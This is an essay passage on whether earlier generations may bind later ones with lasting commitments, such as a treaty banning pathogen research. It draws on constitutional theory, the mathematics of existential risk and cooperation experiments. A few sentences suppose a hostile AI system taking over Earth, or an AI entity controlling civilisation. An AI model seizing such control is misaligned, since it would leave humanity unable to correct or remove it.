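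Holmes also defends rules that take choices away, arguing that an earlier generation may restrict the next one to stop it from enslaving the one after that. In *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, Rose (2016) similarly argues against Jefferson that a generation left completely unbound will be free to bind its own successors however it likes. Anyone who wants every generation to govern itself must therefore want some limits on each.

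Rose admits this imposes a value on later people, some of whom might be content with fewer choices. He replies that the living cannot avoid shaping their successors' lives, and that refusing to bind them for the sake of their freedom imposes the same value. He recommends what he calls reflective paternalism, which means considering future people's right to govern themselves while accepting that present decisions will affect them anyway. He also advises keeping constitutional restrictions to a minimum.

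Defenders of constitutions often compare them to the ropes in the story of Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Waldron objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that Ulysses bound only himself and knew in advance that the song would make him irrational. People who write a constitution also bind others, who may reject its terms after careful thought.

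Waldron's own example is a woman who settles her religious doubts, locks up her theological books and tells a friend never to return the key. Months later the doubts come back and she asks for the key. The friend would be right to keep car keys from a drunk, but keeping this key would mean taking one side in the woman's serious argument with herself.

It is hard to say which of these people the later researchers resemble. Scientists who have spent their careers on a project, and patients desperate for it to continue, may underestimate its dangers, and the signatories could have foreseen that. But the researchers may know far more about containment than the signatories did. If they reject the ban because they have better evidence, the signatories are in the position of the friend with the key.

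The treaty also becomes less like self-binding over time. Rose notes that people born soon after a law is passed remain a minority for decades. If everyone votes from 18 and dies at 80, with equal numbers at every age, people born after the signing will make up half the electorate after 49 years. Until then, most voters will have been alive when the treaty was signed, though many were children. After two hundred years, no voter will have been alive then.

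Holmes's argument about three generations does not need the comparison with Ulysses. It resembles the ordinary case for a law against injuring other people, which does not depend on whether the offender is drunk. Waldron could still ask why the first generation's opinion about what the third needs should prevail over the second's. One answer is that if the first generation was too cautious, the third can often repair the damage by reviving the research, but no one can reverse an extinction. This answer works only for dangers that later people could not undo, and reviving the research would come too late for a patient who dies while the ban is in force.

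### Who the sovereign people are

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld defends lasting commitments without assuming that later people will be irrational. In *Freedom and Time* (2001), he argues that self-government takes time. Someone who did only what she wanted at each moment could not raise a child or write a novel, and he would not call her free. In his view, a people likewise governs itself by making commitments and keeping them over generations, even when the current majority would prefer something else.

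But the same person starts and finishes a novel. The comparison works only if the citizens of different centuries belong to one people that can have commitments of its own.

Alessandro Ferrara takes that view in *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023). On his sequential view, the whole series of generations authors a constitution, and the living are only one segment of that series. He thinks a constitutional court should represent all generations, so it must not let past generations' decisions "evaporate" as the living make new commitments. He rejects the serial view, on which a generation may treat its constitution as a buyer treats a house or car, without regard to what previous owners did with it.

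Gosseries defends the serial view by asking what gives a court's interpretation its authority. He denies that the court must follow what the polity meant by a clause a century ago, or even what the court itself said last year. Judges should still explain why they are departing from a precedent, because people need to be able to predict their rulings. Gosseries would give the interpretation of people now alive more democratic weight than those of past generations, even when past generations outnumber them. He acknowledges that this is in tension with theories that treat democracy as an exchange of arguments, since the dead may have left good arguments.

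Suppose the pathogen treaty bans "organisms", and two centuries later chemists build a deadly self-copying molecule that no drafter had imagined. Judges who followed Ferrara would ask what the ban has meant to the people over its whole history. Gosseries would let judges consult the drafters' reasons, but only to weigh how good those reasons are. Judges using either approach might well reach the same ruling, since the drafters wanted to stop anything of this kind from killing billions of people, and that is still a good reason for the ban.

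The two views differ more over why gambling on extinction is wrong. If the sovereign people includes every generation, most of its members may not have been born yet, so a living majority that took the gamble would exceed its authority. On the serial view, the majority could act within its authority and still treat later people unjustly. Gosseries accepts that the living have duties of justice to future people, so he can also condemn the gamble.

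One practical weakness of Ferrara's account is that a court trying to speak for the whole people would have to rely mainly on the texts and rulings of past generations, because future generations have left none. He is also writing about the people of a particular polity. Humanity has no shared constitution, and the parties to a worldwide treaty probably do not form one people in his sense.

### Which commitments later choice depends on

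People can describe almost anything useful as a precondition of later choice. A cure, for example, lets patients live to make more choices, so someone could defend the forbidden research on the same ground as the ban. Holmes's argument needs a stricter test, such as whether breaking the rule could leave a whole generation unable to decide anything important or to correct its mistakes.

A ban on releasing an organism that could kill everyone passes this test. So does a ban on seizing permanent control of the world's governments, since people under such a regime could not vote it out. Rules that help later people find errors, such as a duty to record why the negotiators chose each limit, also have a good claim. A partly arbitrary rule, such as the treaty's 30 per cent threshold, has a weaker claim. A ban on all research into dangerous diseases would probably fail, since it could leave later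 people less able to survive a natural pandemic.

The test is harder to apply when a treaty only reduces the probability of extinction. Suppose the chance that an engineered pathogen ends humanity is 2 per cent a century without the treaty and 0.5 per cent with it. Over two centuries, the treaty raises humanity's chance of surviving this threat from about 96 per cent to 99 per cent. In about three cases out of a hundred, it keeps people alive to make choices, but in about ninety-six they would have survived anyway and the treaty has only removed an option. The three cases may still matter more, because the loss in them is total and permanent. But someone who says the treaty is necessary for later freedom is making a judgement about how much a small chance of losing all choices should count against the near certainty of losing one.

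### When inaction restricts later people

Later generations may not be free even if earlier ones leave them no rules. In its 2021 climate ruling, the German Constitutional Court used an estimate that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward as its share of a worldwide limit. The emissions allowed by the climate statute up to 2030 would have used up most of that amount. Because the court read the constitution as requiring Germany to become climate-neutral, later governments would have had to make very steep cuts. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so those cuts could have restricted nearly every kind of freedom.

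A simplified budget shows how delay has this effect. Suppose a country may emit 10 units in total and currently emits 0.8 a year. If it starts now and cuts by the same amount each year, it can take 25 years to reach zero. If it waits 10 years, it will have 2 units left and only 5 years to reach zero. Had it started at once, people at that point would still have 15 years to finish the cuts.

The court told the legislature to set out by the end of 2022 how emissions would fall after 2030, but it did not order faster cuts before then. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut on 1990 levels to 65 per cent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The judges had used a lasting constitution to restrain an elected legislature for the sake of later freedom, in line with Holmes's argument.

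States that refused to sign the pathogen treaty could restrict later people in a similar way. If dozens of countries learned to make and stockpile these pathogens, later governments might have to search laboratories without warning and watch every trained biologist. An early ban might mean giving up a few research programmes, but it might also make most of that surveillance unnecessary.

The comparison with a carbon budget is imperfect, however. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so every tonne emitted now reduces how much later generations can emit within the budget. But if a generation runs a 10 per cent risk of extinction and survives, its successors do not have to be safer to compensate. They are worse off only if it passes the danger on to them, through stockpiles, knowledge of how to make more, or governments used to taking such risks.

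## How low the risk must stay, and for how long

The arguments so far give later people reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but they leave open how small the danger must be and for how many generations it must stay small. Two quantities help here. Period risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe within one period, here a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over a whole run of centuries. Humanity survives the run only by surviving every century in it, so if the period risk is *r* in each of *N* centuries,

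cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, humanity has about a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving 100 centuries. If one of those centuries carries a 10 per cent risk instead, the chance falls to about 81.5 per cent. If ten of them do, it falls to about 32 per cent.

These percentages don't depend on when the dangerous centuries come, but the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive does. Humanity can expect to complete about 36 of the hundred centuries if the ten dangerous ones come first, and about 91 if they come last. An agreement that only postponed dangerous work would therefore do some good, even if nobody ever learned to do the work safely.

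### Targets for a thousand years and for a billion

The table gives the highest constant risk per century at which humanity would have a 50 or 90 per cent chance of surviving for various periods.

| Time to survive | Even chance | 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 15 | 1 in 95 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 95 million |

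Restraint alone would probably not meet the stricter targets. *High risk, low reward*, a companion to Thorstad's paper on moral mathematics, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural dangers for a million years. To meet the stricter targets, later generations would have to build defences as well as keep the bans they inherited, and some defences are dangerous. Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth.

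Thorstad uses the formula for cumulative risk to criticise a claim of Bostrom's. Bostrom assumes that a billion people will live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes about 10^16 future lives. He says that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this reduction is enormous, because it would give humanity at least a one in a hundred million chance of surviving ten million centuries. Even that chance requires a very low risk per century. His working paper puts it at about 1.6 in a million, while the formula gives about 1.8. The discrepancy does not affect his argument, since both figures are roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many writers estimate for this century.

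He also considers a case in which people aim for a risk of one in a million per century, but the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. He says it would take at least 100,000 generations with no risk at all to offset this. The figure is closer to 105,000, because the probabilities multiply.

But it is unclear what "offset" means here. Calculated before the gamble, the average risk would return to the target after 105,000 perfectly safe centuries. By the time those centuries begin, however, humanity has either died out or survived. If it has survived and the danger has passed, people have the same prospects as they would have had if their ancestors had been careful.

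Suppose the signatories of the pathogen treaty want humanity to have a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving 100 centuries, and the first generation then runs a 10 per cent risk. Even if every later generation eliminated all risk, the chance as seen from the start would be only 90 per cent. But the people who survive the first century can return to a risk of 0.1 per cent per century and have a 90.6 per cent chance of surviving the other 99, so they don't have to make up for the risk their ancestors took. Nor is a generation entitled to take more risk because its ancestors were careful, since its chances depend only on the dangers still ahead. Thorstad's figure is a good measure of how much harm one generation can do, but not of how much later generations must reduce risk.

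### What a temporary commitment achieves

*High risk, low reward* begins with a model from Ord in which every century has the same value and the same risk, *r*. The expected number of further centuries is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 if the risk is 20 per cent. If an agreement cuts the risk to 1 per cent for ten centuries, after which it returns to 20 per cent, the expected number rises to about 13. It rises to about 64 if the agreement holds for a hundred centuries, and to 99 if it holds for ever.

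The first century of compliance adds 0.95 of a century to the expected length of humanity's future. Each later century adds slightly less, because humanity is less likely to have survived to benefit. An agreement that lasts a thousand years and then collapses more than triples the expected length. The gain depends only on the total time people comply, so ten successive agreements of a century each would do as much good as one that lasts a thousand years.

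A temporary agreement cannot produce the enormous benefits that some writers expect. Even if it removed all risk for ten centuries, it would add only ten centuries to the expected future, because the old risk would then return. To do much better, people today would have to lower the risk in very distant centuries. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now will still exist, or have successors, in millions of years.

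In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán examines how the value of a small reduction in risk depends on its "persistence", or how long it lasts. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years. If the underlying risk is constant, a reduction that lasts 500 years is worth about six times as much as one that lasts 50. Extending it to 2,000 years makes it worth only about 50% more.

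Making a risk reduction last longer matters more if dangerous times return. Muñoz Morán also models a future with two dangerous periods separated by a safe one. In that case, extending the reduction from 500 to 2,000 years more than doubles its value, apparently because it then covers the second dangerous period. He hypothesizes that few reductions last longer than 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken them. If he is right, a treaty meant to last for centuries is unlikely to keep risk down for that long.

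### Other dangers in the background

The value of keeping an agreement also depends on dangers it does not cover, which Thorstad calls background risk. Suppose again that the pathogen treaty lowers the risk from engineered pathogens from 2 to 0.5 per cent a century. If other dangers add 18 per cent, the treaty raises the expected number of further centuries from 4 to only about 4.4. If they add 0.1 per cent, it raises the number from about 47 to about 166. Later generations would therefore gain far more from the treaty if they and their successors also kept other risks low.

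Thorstad applies this point to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years. If the biological risk is 2 per cent a century, the programme costs about 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. Once Thorstad includes a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to about $50. The cost rises to $250 if the programme reduces the risk only in this century.

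By his formulas, a small reduction in risk that lasts for ever is worth about 1/*r* times as much as one that lasts a century, where *r* is the total risk. That is 5 times as much if the total risk is 20 per cent, and 100 times as much if it is 1 per cent. Binding remote generations is therefore most valuable if they will be fairly safe from everything else, because a very dangerous future will probably leave few generations to bind.

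### Existential security

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes a more ambitious goal, existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He does not think people can reduce the risk to zero, so he proposes a strict "risk budget" for humanity's entire future, to be divided among the generations. The online essay *what is existential security* collects these passages.

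A constant risk of 1 per cent a century would exceed any such budget, because humanity would last only about 100 more centuries on average. But Ord calculates that if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on, humanity would have about a 90.46 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

In Ord's example, later generations must keep the risk much lower than the first does. The fifty-first century could run a risk of only about 1 in 19,000, and the hundred-and-first only about 1 in 3.8 million. If progress stopped after ten reductions, the risk would stay at about 0.35 per cent a century, and humanity could expect some 286 more centuries. Ord thinks steady progress may be easier than it looks. Research on catastrophic dangers, or an institution that manages them well, can reduce the risk in many centuries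 at once. There may also be a limit to how many dangerous technologies people can invent.

*what is existential security* points out that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were low enough. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would total only about 1 per cent over a trillion years. A falling risk does not guarantee security if it falls too slowly. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century, half a per cent in the second, a third of a per cent in the third, and so on for ever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. But humanity would still have about an 85 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, so an agreement could fall short of permanent security and still achieve nearly everything its makers could reasonably hope for.

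### Will the dangerous period end?

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. It goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves and then either learn to limit its use or perish.

*High risk, low reward* shows that the value of reducing risk today depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during that period and 0.1 per cent a century afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts ten centuries, the same reduction is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, only 0.1. The paper compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has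 good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and might do better to enjoy the time he has.

Under the hypothesis, how long an agreement must last depends on why the risk would stay low after the danger has passed. People can let the agreement lapse if the dangerous technology disappears or becomes harmless. But if the risk is low only because every generation keeps the rules, the agreement has to last indefinitely, and the danger will return when somebody breaks it.

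Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, which would require each generation to stay wise. Thorstad thinks this hope lacks detail. Ord lists unity among the virtues that humanity might acquire, but Thorstad argues that greater unity would have a limited effect. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and fewer than seven times as many as China or India, which each have more than 15 per cent. He infers that unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to countries with at least 5 per cent. This seems to underestimate the effect of unity, because rival states also take risks that neither wants, for fear of falling behind, and a single government would have no rival. But even if unity made the risk itself twenty times lower, it would fall only from 20 per cent to 1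 per cent a century.

Settling other planets might protect humanity without anyone having to keep complying with an agreement, since a disaster on one planet could leave the others unharmed. Thorstad accepts that this would help against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen, or from a hostile AI system that had taken over Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but he thinks humanity is many millennia from building them.

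He also questions the claim that richer societies will buy enough safety to end the danger. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. Such an entity would not need to persuade later people to comply, because they would have no choice. But an oppressive entity that nobody could remove would be an existential catastrophe on the wider definition that Bostrom and Greaves discuss.

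### Replies from uncertainty

Many of Thorstad's critics object to his assumption of a constant risk. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023) presented a version of his argument online, and a reader, Dan Keys, replied with a two-stage example. In it, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a billion. People now would need only to raise the first chance from 1 to 1.01 per cent to achieve the reduction that Bostrom described.

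Keys shows that the present generation would not have to make a huge improvement itself. But his second stage still requires an average risk of less than one in a million per century, so later generations would have to be extraordinarily safe. Thorstad answered that a constant risk can serve as a rough average if the risk does not vary much. He added that using the average makes the future look better than it is if most of the danger comes early. He also asked why the risk should decline at all if technology causes it and is advancing quickly.

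*Extinction risk and longtermism* criticises the assumption of a constant extinction risk, using the example of the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The review assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The essay argues that the second figure is much too low and that people should allow for uncertainty about the annual rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, for instance, thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.4 per cent. The results differ because, if humanity survives that long, the lower rate was almost certainly the true one.

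The same essay distinguishes state risks, which last as long as people are exposed to them, from transition risks, which people face only once. Nuclear war is a state risk. The arrival of superintelligent AI, if it can be built, may be a transition risk, because people who came through it safely might not face it again. Engineered pathogens look more like a state risk, since people who know how to make them could do so in any century. On this view, an agreement about AI might need to hold only during the transition, whereas the pathogen treaty would have to hold for as long as the knowledge survived and no reliable defence existed.

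The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, a subjective judgement by its author. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, December 2025) makes a similar argument. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that humanity can ever reduce existential risk to almost nothing and, if people prevent one catastrophe, only a 10 per cent chance of surviving other threats until then. Together these doubts make preventing the catastrophe about 100 times less valuable. But by one estimate the future could contain 10^52 happy people, and a hundredth of that is still an immense number.

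A smaller example shows why even a modest chance of lower risk matters. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century, and a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.01 per cent a century after two centuries. The expected number of further centuries is about 644, of which the hopeful case contributes 640. If the hopeful case had only a one in 10,000 chance, it would contribute less than one century.

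The result therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of the hopeful case. Thorstad had told earlier critics that such probabilities are "statements in need of argument". A commenter on the December post, mhendric, objected that its case for reducing risk now relies on a powerful technology that could remove all other dangers, which many people do not expect. Another, Arepo, observed that in ordinary life the expected payoff often falls as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason why astronomical rewards should be different. Arepo thought the spread of civilisation to many star systems was a stronger argument for lasting safety.

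Even if the critics are right that reducing risk now is extremely valuable, agreements may not have to bind people for ever. If risk falls because a danger has disappeared or because humanity lives around many stars, the agreement needs to last only until that happens. But if risk stays low only because people keep complying, the hopeful case in the example depends on their doing so for some 10,000 centuries. A critic who gives that case a 10 per cent chance therefore needs some evidence about how generations behave when safety requires sacrifices and most of the benefit goes to their successors.

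## Whether later generations would comply: models and experiments

Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that successive generations would keep existential risk low. Keeping it low may require large sacrifices, and may not be possible at all. Each generation would suffer only a tiny part of the loss from an existential catastrophe, because most of it falls on people who would have lived later. Most people are impatient and only moderately altruistic. Finally, a generation has few ways to monitor or punish its successors, so each generation is tempted to defect.

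These obstacles affect some agreements more than others. The pathogen treaty might require little sacrifice for decades at a time, until a disease appears that the forbidden research could cure. Someone who broke the treaty might also die in the resulting outbreak, so even selfish people have some reason to be careful.

### Selfish generations and a risky technology

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, models how much care such people would take. Each person is young for one period and old for the next. The young decide whether to use a new technology, which brings them a private benefit *s*. Nobody knows whether it is dangerous. If it is, each use has a probability *λ* of causing a catastrophe that costs everyone alive, old or young, 1 unit of welfare. A catastrophe would prove the danger, and nobody would use the technology again. If people use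 it and nothing goes wrong, their estimate *p* of the probability that it is dangerous falls to

*p*(1 − *λ*)/(1 − *pλ*).

For example, suppose *s* is 0.2, *λ* is 0.5, and people value a unit of welfare in old age at 90 per cent of a unit in youth. Someone who thought only about her youth would use the technology if *p* was below 40 per cent, since her expected harm would then be less than 0.2. But she will also be alive when the next generation chooses. If she uses the technology safely, her successors will become more confident and may use it when she is old and gains nothing from it, which gives her a reason to abstain. If she expects them to use it whatever she does, she has a reason to use it first, because she gets the benefit and, if she causes a catastrophe, it will at least stop them from causing another in her old age.

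As a result, many different patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves. With these numbers, a society could settle on using the technology whenever *p* is below a cut-off anywhere from about 28 to 73 per cent. If *p* is 50 per cent, one society might use the technology and another abstain, although their members are equally selfish and believe the same things about the danger. They differ only in what they expect their successors to do.

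An agreement could therefore be useful even if it had no authority over later generations. If a treaty led each generation to expect restraint from the next, restraint could become the best choice for each of them. But in the model, expectations of recklessness can also be self-fulfilling, and Pitsuwan leaves open how a society could reach the best outcome.

For a planner who counts every generation's welfare but discounts later periods at the same rate, the best cut-off in this example is about 58 per cent. The planner accepts some danger because all later generations learn from a safe trial. Selfish people can reach this cut-off only if they value the next period at about 61 to 96 per cent of the present one. Below that range, every stable pattern involves too much use of the technology, and above it, every stable pattern involves too little.

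These results assume that people recover from the catastrophe. Pitsuwan also considers permanent damage, which is closer to an existential catastrophe. People then lose the motive to go first, because a catastrophe in their youth would also harm them in old age. This makes them more careful, and in the example the possible cut-offs fall to between about 17 and 28 per cent. They are still less careful than the planner, whose cut-off falls further, to about 10 per cent, because the planner also counts the harm to everyone born later.

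People also learn unusually fast in this example. One safe trial lowers a *p* of 40 per cent to 25 per cent, but would lower it only to 39.8 per cent if a dangerous technology caused a catastrophe in just 1 per cent of trials. A generation that relaxed the pathogen treaty without an accident would therefore have learned little about whether its successors could safely do the same.

In Pitsuwan's model, the old favour caution because an accident could hurt them and they have no share in the profits. In Rangel's model of pensions, by contrast, the oldest voters opposed spending on the future because nobody could punish them later. Giving young and old equal power in Pitsuwan's model leads to too little experimentation when the damage is temporary. Some extra caution might be an improvement if the damage were permanent, though Pitsuwan does not model equal power and permanent damage together.

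### Danger and impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people's concern for their descendants may help less than one would hope, because the danger itself makes people impatient. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average. At that rate, a benefit 20 years away is worth about a three-hundredth of the same benefit today. Economists modelling whole economies usually assume a rate of about 5 per cent, which would make the future benefit worth more than a third of the same benefit today.

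Their own model leaves out every reason for impatience except the risk of death. In each period, an individual has a probability *m* of dying and humanity has a probability *M* of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of consumption by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each period she has to wait. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself multiplies by (1 − *M*) alone if children replace the people who die, because somebody in the family will still enjoy the benefit unless humanity goes extinct.

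If the annual risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent and the annual risk of dying from other causes is 1 per cent, the selfish person values a benefit 50 years away at about 58 per cent of the same benefit now, and the family values it at about 95 per cent. If they believe the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, these figures fall to about 37 and 61 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater danger have less incentive to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for people who believe a particular measure would succeed, because such people would also expect a longer future.

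That exception is larger than it may appear. Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates but do not model spending on prevention. If every year of human life has the same value, cutting this year's extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a year, whether the risk is 0.1 or 1 per cent. At the higher risk, the cut lowers the chance of extinction by more but protects a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel out. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future year, however, adds about 111 years to humanity's expected future at the lower risk and only about 11 at the higher one. The paradox therefore applies more to modest long-term commitments than to immediate precautions. A treaty that permanently reduced the annual risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent would add 900 expected years.

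The paper recommends binding and enforced treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to counteract this impatience. But the same impatient people would have to sign and keep those treaties, so the recommendation assumes they can commit themselves in a more far-sighted moment.

### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) are more hopeful. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that richer societies will choose more safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk could then rise as a society develops and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

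In their main model, technology *A* sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction *x* that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous production. The annual risk is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *β* is greater than *α*. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 2, doubling *A* doubles the risk if *x* stays the same. But if the planner also halves *x*, people consume as much as before and the risk falls to half its original level.

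At first the planner gives up nothing, and risk rises with technology. Later the planner starts cutting *x*. The parameter *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is above 1, risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely; otherwise a catastrophe is eventually certain. The paper uses 1.5, a central estimate from economics. In a simulation that puts today's annual risk at about 0.1 per cent, risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of never causing its own existential catastrophe.

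In this model, no generation needs to bind another. The best policy at any time depends on the technology people have then, not on what their ancestors decided or promised. If the researchers two centuries after the pathogen treaty kept the ban, it would be because they wanted the safety and could afford it.

But they would have to want a great deal of it. With the simulation's parameters, the amount people could produce would eventually grow about sevenfold each century, while their consumption would only slightly more than double. Three centuries after they began giving up consumption, they would be consuming less than 3 per cent of what they could. Annual risk would fall by only about a third per century. They would still be much richer than anyone today, so the sacrifice might not feel severe. But each generation would have to resist an enormous temptation to consume a little more of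 what it could produce.

If *γ* is above 1, humanity has some chance of lasting survival whatever the planner's discount rate, although a more impatient planner's path is more dangerous. With the simulation's other parameters unchanged, doubling the discount rate from 2 to 4 per cent would eventually make the annual risk about 74 per cent higher at any given date.

A more important assumption is that a single planner counts everyone's losses and everyone follows the planner's decisions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result that faster growth makes humanity safer. A real government can gain from a dangerous technology while other countries share the harm, and becoming richer does not remove its incentive to use that technology.

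Wealth could still make Pitsuwan's selfish generations more careful. In his model, the private benefit of the technology stays at 0.2 however rich people become. If growth reduced that benefit to 0.02 relative to the harm of a temporary catastrophe, even the most reckless stable cut-off would fall from about 73 to 7 per cent. Much of the disagreement between the models therefore comes from different assumptions about whether people get richer and can use their wealth to reduce the danger. Growiec and Prettner take the risk as given, so in their model worrying about it only makes people impatient.

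In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if technological progress stopped altogether, the annual risk would stay above zero for ever and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. They do not oppose regulating dangerous technologies, and they favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. An agreement to ban certain pathogens fits that description better than one to halt all biological research.

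### Five people and a pool

Experiments can test how people behave when only their successors benefit from restraint. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) put people in groups of five and gave the first group a pool of 100 units. Each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance of another, and players gained nothing by leaving units behind.

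When people decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10. But of the 18 pools that continued to a second group, only 4 were still full. Two full pools reached a third group, and none reached a fourth. In most groups, a minority of heavy users had emptied the pool.

In another 20 games, each person voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median amount. Every pool survived to the end of its game.

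Much of the difference comes from how many moderate players a group needs. Suppose moderate players take exactly 10 units each and the others take 20. Without a vote, one heavy user is enough to empty the pool, so all five players must be moderate. If each has a 68 per cent chance of being moderate, that happens in about 15 per cent of groups. With a vote, only three need to be moderate, which happens in about 81 per cent of groups. Players were also more likely to be moderate when they voted. Under voting, 88 per cent proposed 10 units or fewer, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would make their restraint pointless. At that rate, about 99 per cent of groups would save the pool.

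The vote has to cover everyone. In another version of the game, three players followed the median of their own votes while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate thousands of longer games. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of pools survived when everyone followed the vote, compared with only 1.5 per cent when two people in each group were exempt.

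Thorstad's worry about demanding targets also has some support. The researchers lowered the amount a group could safely take from 50 units to 40 and then to 30. Each reduction made a group about 15 percentage points less likely to save the pool, even with voting. Lowering the chance that another group would follow by 10 percentage points had a smaller effect, about 5 points.

Each group of five voted only on what its own members would take, so no vote bound a later group. A majority in any group could have emptied the pool. The result therefore supports Jefferson's hope that each generation can govern itself responsibly more than it supports a permanent treaty. But the experimenters made the result of each vote apply to everyone in the group, and no group could repeal that rule. If the experiment supports entrenching anything, it is a fair procedure for making and enforcing decisions, with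 the decisions themselves left to each generation.

### Punishment, delay and uncertainty

A worldwide agreement may have no central authority that can bind everyone to the result of a vote. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, therefore tested whether people would police one another. Each session had up to four groups of three. In each of the first three groups, members received €10 each, and the game continued to the next group only if they gave up at least €15 in total. If the game reached the fourth group, its members received €5 each and had nothing to decide. In some sessions, after members had decided how much to give up, they could pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group by up to €6 each.

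| Sessions reaching | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Second group | 5 of 17 (29%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Third group | 2 of 17 (12%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Fourth group | 0 of 17 (0%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The results without punishment closely match those of Hauser and colleagues, although the new experiment took place in a laboratory, with smaller groups and more money. Lohse and Waichman also mention a direct replication of the original experiment that found much the same.

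Punishment seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because a session that fails early also counts as a failure in every later row. Among groups that got to decide, 55 per cent succeeded with punishment and 29 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Players had nothing to gain from punishing someone whose greed hurt only later groups. If they did so anyway, or others expected them to, living people can help enforce an agreement on behalf of successors who cannot enforce it themselves.

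Delay makes cooperation harder. In a climate game that Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues published in 2013, groups had to contribute enough money to reach a shared target. Successful players received their reward the next day, received it seven weeks later, or saw it spent on planting trees that would mainly benefit future people. Every group in the tree-planting version missed the target. The seven-week wait discouraged players less, which suggests that cooperation depended on who would benefit as well as on how long the benefit was delayed.

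Players in the voting experiment knew exactly how much they could safely take, but people facing real dangers seldom do. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) set the limit at 40 units but told some players only that it was between 30 and 50. Groups that used median voting still preserved the pools at high rates, while groups without a vote often emptied them whether or not they knew the limit. Balmford and colleagues caution that other forms of democracy can do worse, citing an experiment in which cooperation fell when elected representatives made the decisions.

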